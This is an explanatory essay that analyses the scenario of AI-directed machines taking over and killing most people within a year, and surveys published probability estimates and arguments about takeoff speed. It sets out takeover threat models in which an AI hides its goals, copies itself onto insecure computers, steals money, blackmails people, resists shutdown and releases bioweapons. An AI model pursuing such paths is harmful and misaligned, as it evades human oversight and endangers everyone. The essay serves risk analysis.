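# Robots exterminating humanity within a year: how the scenario would work and how likely it is

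## What the scenario says and what a probability of it would measure

The one-year scenario is a hypothetical catastrophe in which machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) seize control of the world, and most or all living humans die within a year of the seizure's start. Most people know a version of it from the *Terminator* films. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it, take disasters of this kind seriously, but the probabilities they give are nearly always for broader events. The scenario therefore needs an exact definition, which has four parts: who acts, what they gain, what follows, and how long it takes.

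The scenario requires AI systems to direct the attack. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by the news site Axios in September 2026, divides expert worries into two broad paths: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Only the second can lead to the one-year scenario. If a terrorist group designs a virus with a chatbot's help and kills half the world, the case doesn't count, because the group used AI as a weapon. A case can still count if humans take part, for example if a laboratory worker makes the virus because an AI system is paying or blackmailing them.

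The scenario also requires AI systems to end up in control. The usual term is AI takeover, which means that AI systems acting against human intentions gain effectively all power. Power that people give them under an agreement the systems honor doesn't count. A software error that sets off a nuclear war might kill as many people, but it wouldn't fit the scenario because no AI system would end up in control.

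Then most or all people have to die, where "most" means more than half of everyone alive, currently over four billion people. Extinction is a much stricter condition because it requires every human to die. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects a takeover to kill large fractions of humanity but thinks literal extinction is unlikely (*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*). *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. That category requires more deaths than the one-year scenario, but it includes any such event that results from AI, with or without a takeover.

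An AI system could prepare in secret for years, so the one-year limit needs an agreed starting point. The sensible choice is the first open act against human control, with earlier preparation not counted toward the year, because nobody outside could date anything before that act.

A narrower event, the robot version, adds the condition that robots do most of the killing.

### The story in fiction

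Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in January 1921, introduced the word "robot" and told a story of robots exterminating humanity. Čapek credited his brother Josef with inventing the word, which comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh, the world economy comes to depend on them, and they revolt. They storm the factory and spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. Years later the robots' government searches for other survivors and finds none.

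In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer network called Skynet runs American nuclear defence and becomes self-aware. When its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war that destroys most of the human population. Its machines then hunt the survivors until a human resistance defeats it in 2029. The film fits the definitions above awkwardly, because nuclear missiles do most of the killing and the robots have not exterminated the survivors after some three decades. *R.U.R.* is much closer to a true robot version.

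### What researchers' accounts leave out

In researchers' accounts, an AI could attack humanity without being conscious or feeling fear or hatred, unlike Skynet, which attacks because it has become conscious and its makers are trying to destroy it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the reasoning in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*. He starts from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a numerical reward for some results and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Human values are too complex for developers to write down as a reward, so the system will probably be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended. If it is capable enough to plan, it can work out that it will collect less reward if someone switches it off or rewrites its goals, and more if it has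 money and computers. It can also predict that people would interfere, which gives it a reason to hide its goals and plans until they can no longer resist.

Ord's machine pursues reward single-mindedly, but real systems may have messier motives. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a system. Its misaligned AI, Agent-4, runs as hundreds of thousands of copies with a mix of drives to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. Single copies do not resist being turned off, since that happens all the time in ordinary work, but the collective does. Agent-4 cares about what people want about as much as most people care about what insects want. That indifference is not in itself a reason to kill anyone, and whether an AI in power would have such a reason is a separate question.

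Taking power would not require robots either. In the Nautilus excerpt, Ord calls the belief that it would "a major misconception" and blames Hollywood and the media. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control by using words to get millions of other people to fight for them, not by personal strength. Ord then sketches a path that a machine could follow with only an internet connection. The machine hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and pays, persuades or blackmails people into doing what it cannot do itself. Human criminals have already done each of these things. The last step, in which the system escalates, is more speculative. It might improve its own intelligence, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have the people under its control use weapons of mass destruction.

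Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, comparable in size to Earth's, were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, we should worry, and he argues that the same is true of a large population of AIs without bodies. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick argues that an AI fighting a war would have no reason to take on the complex job of manufacturing humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist. Butterick calls the opposite belief the "Skynet fallacy".

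These arguments are convincing about how a takeover might start without robots, but they leave open who would run the power stations once the hired and blackmailed humans were dead. Keeping control could still require robots.

Published scenarios also tend to give robots a small part in the killing. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critique by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes the passage in which humanity dies. The AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. This scenario fits within a year, but biological weapons rather than robots cause most of the deaths.

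### Four clocks

"Within a year" can mean several things. It may refer to the date by which the catastrophe happens, as when Axios reports researchers acknowledging some chance that AI kills off humanity "in the next decade". It may also refer to the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Or it may refer to how long the takeover lasts, or how long the killing lasts.

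The speed of progress is the easiest to mistake for the others. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". His single year covers only the building of the technology, not any extermination that might follow.

Two well-known stories show how far apart the clocks can run.

| Clock | AI 2027, the ending in which the race continues | The first two *Terminator* films |
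|---|---|---|
| Date | Mid-2030 | 29 August 1997 |
| Speed of AI progress | Nine months, from an AI that matches the best human coders (March 2027) to superintelligence (December 2027) | 25 days, from switching Skynet on to self-awareness |
| Length of the takeover | Hidden sabotage from September 2027; about three months of open expansion before the killing | Never complete; the resistance wins in 2029 |
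| Length of the killing | Hours, after a silent infection | Most people in a nuclear war, survivors hunted for decades |

The one-year limit covers the takeover and the killing together, but not when they begin or how fast AI develops beforehand. A superintelligence that took engineers thirty years to build and then killed everyone in a month would fit the scenario, while one built in a year that gradually displaced people over generations would not.

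The table also shows that whether a scenario fits within a year can depend on when the year starts. In AI 2027, nearly three years pass between the first hidden sabotage and the mass deaths, so counting from the sabotage would rule out one of the best-known scenarios of this kind. The scenario fits easily if the year starts at the first open act. That more generous convention makes the one-year scenario somewhat more probable.

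### What "doom" leaves open

Most of the numbers people cite are for p(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. It has no agreed definition, as Axios notes. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such a number himself, told CNN that anybody doing so is "just giving you their gut feeling".

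Permanent loss of control is called disempowerment, meaning that humans never again decide their own future, whether or not they survive. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a LessWrong post, reproduces more of Ord's chapter than the magazine excerpt does, including his statement that a takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity". Ord thinks it could still easily be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently given up control of the future. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that takeover is in one respect a broader category than existential risk, since a world run by AI could in theory turn out better for people. Extinction, disempowerment and takeover therefore overlap but are not degrees of one thing, and a person can think any one of them likely while doubting another.

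People often state a p(doom) without giving a deadline or the assumptions behind it. Some give the overall probability of catastrophe, while others give a conditional probability, such as the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. The two can differ a lot. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, has an overall figure of 10% from that route.

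In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt asks what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over. This question is clearer than most because the assumption is explicit, but the answer is an expected death toll, which is different from a probability of mass death. An expected toll of 25% could mean a one-in-four chance that everybody dies or a certainty that a quarter of humanity does, and in the second case the one-year scenario has no chance of happening. With an expected toll of 25%, the chance that at least half of humanity dies can be at most 50%, since any higher chance would push the average above 25%.

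### Why a narrower event cannot be more probable

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of "extinction or disempowerment from AI this century", then 100 of every 1,000 equally likely futures end that way. To use invented numbers, people might lose control but mostly survive in 60 of those 100, and die out over several years or decades in 25. In the other 15, AI systems seize power and most people are dead within twelve months, so the one-year scenario has a probability of 1.5%. Whatever the real numbers are, that probability can't exceed the forecaster's 10%, because each added detail (a takeover, then mass death, then a deadline, then robots) either removes futures from the count or leaves it the same. For the same reason, a story as specific as AI 2027 is very unlikely to come true as written, however plausible the broader class of scenarios is.

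The 10% is a ceiling on the one-year scenario only if the forecaster's wording covers every case of it, and here the wording has a hole. Imagine a war rather like the one in the films, except that the machines really do gain effective control. They kill most of humanity in the first year, rule for thirty, and then lose to the survivors. Humanity is not extinct, and its loss of control was not permanent. If 5 of the other 900 futures go that way, the one-year scenario has 20 cases and a probability of 2%. With A for the one-year scenario and B for the forecaster's event,

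P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B),

and the 10% limits only the first term. The second is probably small, because survivors would seldom beat an opponent that had already beaten them at full strength. The period has to match as well: a forecast for this century puts no ceiling on the next.

The same arithmetic lets a forecaster build the probability up in steps. Since the one-year scenario requires a takeover,

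P(one-year scenario) = P(takeover) × P(most people die within the year, given a takeover).

If 80 of the 1,000 futures contain a takeover and 20 of those 80 are one-year cases, the probability of the scenario is 8% × 25% = 2%. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 40% and the chance of rapid mass death after it at 5% would also get 2%. Two people can therefore give the same final probability while disagreeing widely about both of the estimates behind it.

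## Published estimates and the questions they answer

No named researcher appears to have published a probability for exactly the one-year scenario. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, came close in 2023, when he put the chance that AI systems suddenly take over the world and then quickly kill everyone below 10%. He gave a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The lower estimate excludes takeovers that leave survivors, which the one-year scenario includes, and he didn't define "quickly". Few other public estimates specify both a sudden takeover and rapid killing.

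In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction, quotes his reply. In the same interview, according to TIME, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

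Legg's year starts when the technology arrives, so the takeoff, the takeover and the killing must all happen within it. That deadline is stricter than the one in the one-year scenario. But his estimate assumes that somebody has already built the AI badly, which makes it higher than an overall probability would be. The estimate also ranges from 5% to 50%, which is too wide to rule out much.

*Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are*, a LessWrong post, describes the films' version as a "Terminator" pathway, in which an AI ignores its creators, decides to take over and kills everyone. The post gives no number but rates this pathway "very unlikely", arguing that computers don't work that way. This argument is weak, because Ord's account of a reward-seeking system that hides its plans doesn't require a computer to behave like Skynet. The post considers it more likely that the United States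 and China will enter an arms race and build autonomous weapons that end up killing everybody. That case wouldn't count here if the weapons were still following orders, because there would be no AI takeover.

### Surveys

The largest survey covers AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. This is the third survey in a series that people usually call the AI Impacts survey, after the organisation behind it. To see how much wording mattered, they gave each respondent who got an extinction question one of three versions:

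- What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- What is the probability of the same outcome within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5% and the mean 14.4%.
- What is the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome? The median of 661 answers was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

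Respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a higher median and mean probability when the question specified inability to control AI than when it asked about AI advances in general, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. But the gap of 3.2 points between the means is more than twice its standard error, and the 2022 survey had produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. A likely explanation is that naming a specific mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. If so, a survey that asked directly about robots exterminating humanity within a year might get inflated answers too.

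The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance. All the versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the probability involves people dying. None of them specified how quickly the deaths would happen. The researchers did ask about the speed of AI progress, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

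People who work on these risks give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a world run by AI as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two attendees who both answered 25% could therefore have meant quite different outcomes.

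### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The commonly asked question closest to the one-year scenario comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the organisers brought together 169 people and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive argument. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

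The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one before 2100 at about 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. For AI causing human extinction by the same date, the medians were about 3% and 0.4%.

The catastrophe question is more useful than the others because it covers every case of the one-year scenario. If AI-directed machines kill more than half of all people in one year, they have also killed more than a tenth in five. So a forecaster's probability for the one-year scenario this century can't be higher than their probability for the catastrophe, which is about 2% for the median superforecaster and about 12% for the median expert. Their probabilities for the one-year scenario should be well below these figures, since the catastrophe question requires a much smaller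 death toll, allows five times as long, and does not require AI systems to end up in control.

The one-year scenario could be less likely than extinction, because an extinction that takes thirty years counts toward the superforecasters' 0.4% median but not toward the one-year scenario. The extinction medians are therefore not lower bounds for the scenario, and we can't infer that superforecasters would put it between 0.4% and 2%.

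Other skilled forecasters have given much higher numbers. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader contrasts the superforecasters' 2.13% with a forecast by thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. They gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no earlier AI catastrophe prevented it. A takeover need not kill anyone, so both figures could be right, but only if no more than about one takeover in twelve would kill a tenth of humanity within five years. Few people who worry about takeover think the risk of so many deaths would be that low, so most of the gap is probably a disagreement about how likely a takeover is.

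### What individuals have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems act in line with human values, agreed in public and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

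People can easily get an estimate's deadline wrong when they repeat it. For example, a summary at the top of the same article gives 10% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of Hubinger's ten.

Hubinger's estimate doesn't specify a speed, but its ten-year deadline partly limits how long extinction could take. Today's systems can't take over the world, so better ones would have to appear first, leaving less time for extinction by 2036. That rules out any change that takes generations, but a takeover followed by three or four years of killing would still count for Hubinger, though not for the one-year scenario. He also requires everybody to die, so his figure is not strictly a ceiling on the probability of the one-year scenario.

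The optimists described by the newspaper answer that people noticed and fixed earlier threats, such as the Y2K computer bug, before they became disasters. They also argue that even very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Some cynics suspect the big companies of publicizing the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That motive would explain a company's official warnings better than warnings from an employee who has just resigned over the danger.

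Geoffrey Hinton usually gives a figure of 10% to 20%, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents as the chance that AI causes human extinction, with no deadline. In 2024, however, he put his personal estimate of the existential threat at more than 50%. He may give the lower figure to allow for the views of colleagues who disagree with him. He says any such number is a gut feeling.

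Other well-known figures are as hard to compare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many different outcomes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave a more concrete estimate than most. When an interviewer asked her in 2023 for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100, she said about 20%, off the top of her head. Some estimates cover only one step of the argument. The economist Robin Hanson gives a 1% chance that one AI suddenly outgrows and destroys the world, Paul Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction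 if a takeover happens.

At the other extreme, a comment under *AI Might Kill Everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that puts the chance of doom at a few percent, estimates the risk of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years at about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Hubinger's figure is about a million times higher. The comment starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, around a million years, which by itself suggests a risk of about one in 100,000 per decade. This kind of reasoning is a good check on vague fears, but it assumes that the next ten years will resemble an ordinary decade in the life of a mammal species. The two sides disagree about whether it matters that no earlier mammal built machines that might outthink it.

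| Source and date | Event | Deadline | Speed specified? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, 2023 | AI suddenly takes over and kills everyone | None | Yes, "quickly" | Single digits |
| Legg, 2011 | Extinction, if AI is badly built | One year after human-level AI | Yes, through the deadline | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | No | Median 5% |
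| Same survey | Same outcome from AI advances | 100 years | No | Median 5% |
| Same survey | Same outcome from inability to control AI | None | No | Median 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | No | Median 25% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | Yes, within five years | Medians: experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
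| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | No | Medians: experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
| Samotsvety forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | No | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction from AI | Ten years | No | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction from AI | None | No | 10% to 20% |
| Commenter on *AI Might Kill Everyone* | Extinction, any cause | Ten years | No | 0.00001% |

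### Wording and selection

Grace and colleagues found that small changes of wording could shift the answers a great deal. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two achievements are almost the same, but the combined forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The effect can be much larger for questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events.

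AI researchers are probably harder to sway than the graduates were, since they have more practice with numbers. Those who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher figures, which suggests that further reflection would not sharply lower their estimates. Even so, a median of 5% is hard to take literally, because people naturally write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and someone who means one in a thousand might write it too.

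The estimates also depend on who responded. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. That is normal for a survey of this size, but people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. The selection is much stronger among the summit attendees, because people who think extinction from AI is very unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it. The list of alarmed scientists on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes only people who signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so it is good evidence that serious researchers are worried but can't be used to estimate how many are.

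It is also unclear how much the tournament's experts knew about AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more concerned about AI than most of the others. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his group may have been unrepresentative. If his impression was typical, a difference in understanding of the technology doesn't fully explain the gap between 12% and 2%.

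Discussion does not necessarily bring the sides together. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The wide spread of estimates may come from a single group with widely varying views. *Various AI doom pathways* describes a poll in which many people chose very low probabilities of doom and many chose very high ones, and concludes that the two camps must be using fundamentally different methods. A reader replied that a single bell curve fits the answers well on a log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), where the step from 10% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 0.1%. The reader's curve is centred at about 8%, with a standard deviation of about 5 in log-odds, which puts roughly two-thirds of people between 0.06% and 92%.

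### The missing track record

Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction like the one that earns weather forecasters trust, which comes from checking thousands of predictions against the next day's weather. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these concerned short-term matters such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI test scores. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, so the results give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 2% or the experts' 12%.

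Another pattern in the tournament suggests that a lack of feedback affects forecasts. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. One explanation is that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. The same could easily be true of people convinced that the risk is negligible.

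The forecasts are also very hard to falsify, because extinction would leave nobody to check them and survival would be only weak evidence for one over another. Humanity's survival to 2036 has a chance of up to 90% under Hubinger's estimate and is almost certain under the estimate of one in ten million. Someone who found the two equally credible at the start, and took Hubinger's figure for extinction as exactly 10%, should give his estimate 47% credence and the other 53% if humanity is still here in 2036.

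A claim about how AI could kill everyone is easier to test than a percentage. An article in Scientific American describes an attempt to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. Researchers can test that hypothesis one weapon at a time, without waiting to see whether humanity dies out.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to p(doom) on other grounds, although it considers the danger extreme. A single number does not distinguish a person who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe from one who thinks it could but won't. Listeners who assume that a high number always means "can't" may give up on prevention. The book favors giving several probabilities, each for a different response by society, which would also make changes of mind easier to interpret. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for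 AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Those figures alone don't show whether he had become more worried about the technology or about the people in charge of it.

### What mistakes about AI progress imply

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor track record. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were already using AI to answer problems that had been open for decades.

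Such forecasts can also shift quickly. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Grace and colleagues report that fourteen months later the date had moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains part of the change. Forecasts for narrower tasks were steadier. Of the 32 that both surveys covered, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

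The risk of extinction depends on more than the pace of AI, so forecasters who expected too little of AI did not necessarily underestimate that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster in 2022 saw a 60% chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and a 3.5% chance that it would cause one if it existed. Multiplying them gives 2.1%, close to the tournament median. If recent progress convinced this person that such AI was certain to arrive by 2100, the result would rise to 3.5%, still far below Samotsvety's 25%. Pessimists and optimists differ mostly on the second number, the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, which mathematics tests don't measure directly.

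Mistakes about timing matter far more for a short deadline. If the same person raised their estimate of the chance that capable AI arrives within ten years from 5% to 50%, their estimate of the ten-year risk would rise from about 0.2% to about 1.8%, even with the 3.5% unchanged.

The 3.5% could change. Faster progress should raise it by leaving less time to make systems safe and pass laws, but better AI could lower it by helping people find security holes and detect new diseases. The researchers' mistakes about mathematics are a good reason to distrust anyone who relies on dangerous AI being many decades away, but a much weaker reason to think that such AI would try to take over or would kill people if it succeeded.

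## How fast AI systems could gain the power to take over

AI systems can't take over until they can beat everyone who would try to stop them. The time they need to reach that point doesn't count toward the one-year limit, but it still affects the risk. A takeoff of a few months would leave people little time to notice a problem or pass a law, and a project that was slightly ahead at the start could finish with far better AI than anyone else.

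### The feedback loop

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI can help build better AI. Researchers design training methods, write code and run experiments. If AI systems do that work well, the next systems will be better at AI research, so the generation after them should arrive sooner. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its most extreme form is an intelligence explosion.

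Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes the loop with two equations. Let I be the ability of AI systems. While humans of constant skill do the research, ability rises by the same amount each year, so dI/dt = c. Once the AIs do it, the rate depends on how good they already are:

dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = Ae^(kt).

This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time, and it need not be fast. The world economy has grown exponentially for a long time without exploding. For a real explosion, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. Suppose that every time AI ability doubles, research runs s times as fast, but the next doubling requires d times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the results look like this:

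| d/s | First four doublings, in months | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | About 3 years |
| 1 (Tomasik's equation) | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | About 8 years |

When d/s is 0.75, the doubling times add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings occur, so ability in the model becomes infinite within that time. Physical limits would prevent this in any real system, but the system might be able to overpower humanity well before it reached those limits.

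Most disagreements about takeoff speed are about d and s, both of which can change during a takeoff. The work per doubling, d, is high if researchers make the easy discoveries first. Hanson's example, which Tomasik quotes, is that computers made engineers much more productive for decades without accelerating the improvement of chips, because chips became harder to design. The speed-up, s, is low if AI can't accelerate some essential part of the work. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the overall pace. OpenAI lists computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

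Some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Some past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on ever larger computers, and an AI improving its software on a fixed supply of chips might not make the same gains. Davidson thinks this would probably slow the AI's progress only slightly, because AI companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

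Tomasik has a more basic doubt. Human researchers currently improve systems less intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than improving systems as intelligent as themselves, so progress should be fastest before AI takes over its own development. This reasoning leaves out the number of researchers, since a company can run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its computers allow. Tomasik accepts that speed and copying are perhaps the best arguments for a fast takeoff.

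### One project or many

A feedback loop could speed up the whole industry or put a single project far ahead of the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008 and before an audience in June 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did.

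Yudkowsky supported the motion. He thinks a few deep improvements in design could make an AI far more capable, and he cites human evolution as evidence. He argues that humans surpass chimpanzees mostly because human brains have better algorithms. An AI project that found a comparable improvement could get far ahead of rivals that lacked it. Computers are also fast. According to someone who listened to the recording, Yudkowsky equated eight hours of thinking on a laptop with 2,500 years of thinking in a human brain, which would make the laptop about 2.7 million times faster.

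Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like that. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and that big insights usually need many small ones to work. He sees intelligence as a large collection of fairly specialised tools, so a small team would have to get ahead in hundreds of areas at once. He also reads the research on human origins differently, and thinks language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain.

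Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in 2011. Hanson concluded that year that one team was quite unlikely to find a design that would take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

Events since then have not settled the matter. In 2019 Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that looks much too long given the progress of 2026. But that progress has come from several large companies working in parallel, which is closer to what he expected than to a small team with a secret insight.

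Hanson's 1% estimate for an AI suddenly destroying the world comes second-hand from an online discussion. One participant explained that Hanson meant an AI from a very small group, one that starts at a millionth or less of the world economy and very quickly outgrows the rest. The estimate excludes AI from large companies or governments, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a system that OpenAI or Anthropic might build. It also excludes wars that begin with an AI arms race. The same participant said Hanson's estimate of existential risk from AI as a whole is between 1% and 50%.

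It is also a poor guide to what a government might do. A commenter on the 2011 debate notes that a state can start with a large share of the world's research resources and keep its results secret. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and a four-year lead in AI could be decisive if AI were improving quickly.

Tomasik expects a slow takeoff, though he doesn't rule out a fast one. He says even the most important advances in machine learning might halve error rates, which is valuable but far from a leap to superintelligence. Companies have a strong incentive to sell partly capable AI as soon as it is useful, so he thinks society should have years of experience with it before any system matches people at everything. By then people would also have specialised AI tools to help them respond to a rogue system.

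His prediction about early products has held up well, but the public doesn't see everything. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and still used only internally when outside evaluators reported on them in November. A rapid gain inside a company could go unnoticed outside it for at least some months.

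### From the laboratory to the economy

An AI can become very capable in a laboratory long before it has much influence over the world. Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034, and estimates how long several further steps would take from there.

| From AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to... | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
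|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, given laboratories and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander argues that the gap to genius-level AI could be short because computers needed only a few years to go from beating professionals at chess and Go to beating everyone. The gap could be longer if computing power runs short, or if having so little superhuman work to learn from makes it hard for AI to surpass people. He calls AI self-improvement one of the biggest blanks in his thinking. It could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he doubts that anyone knows which.

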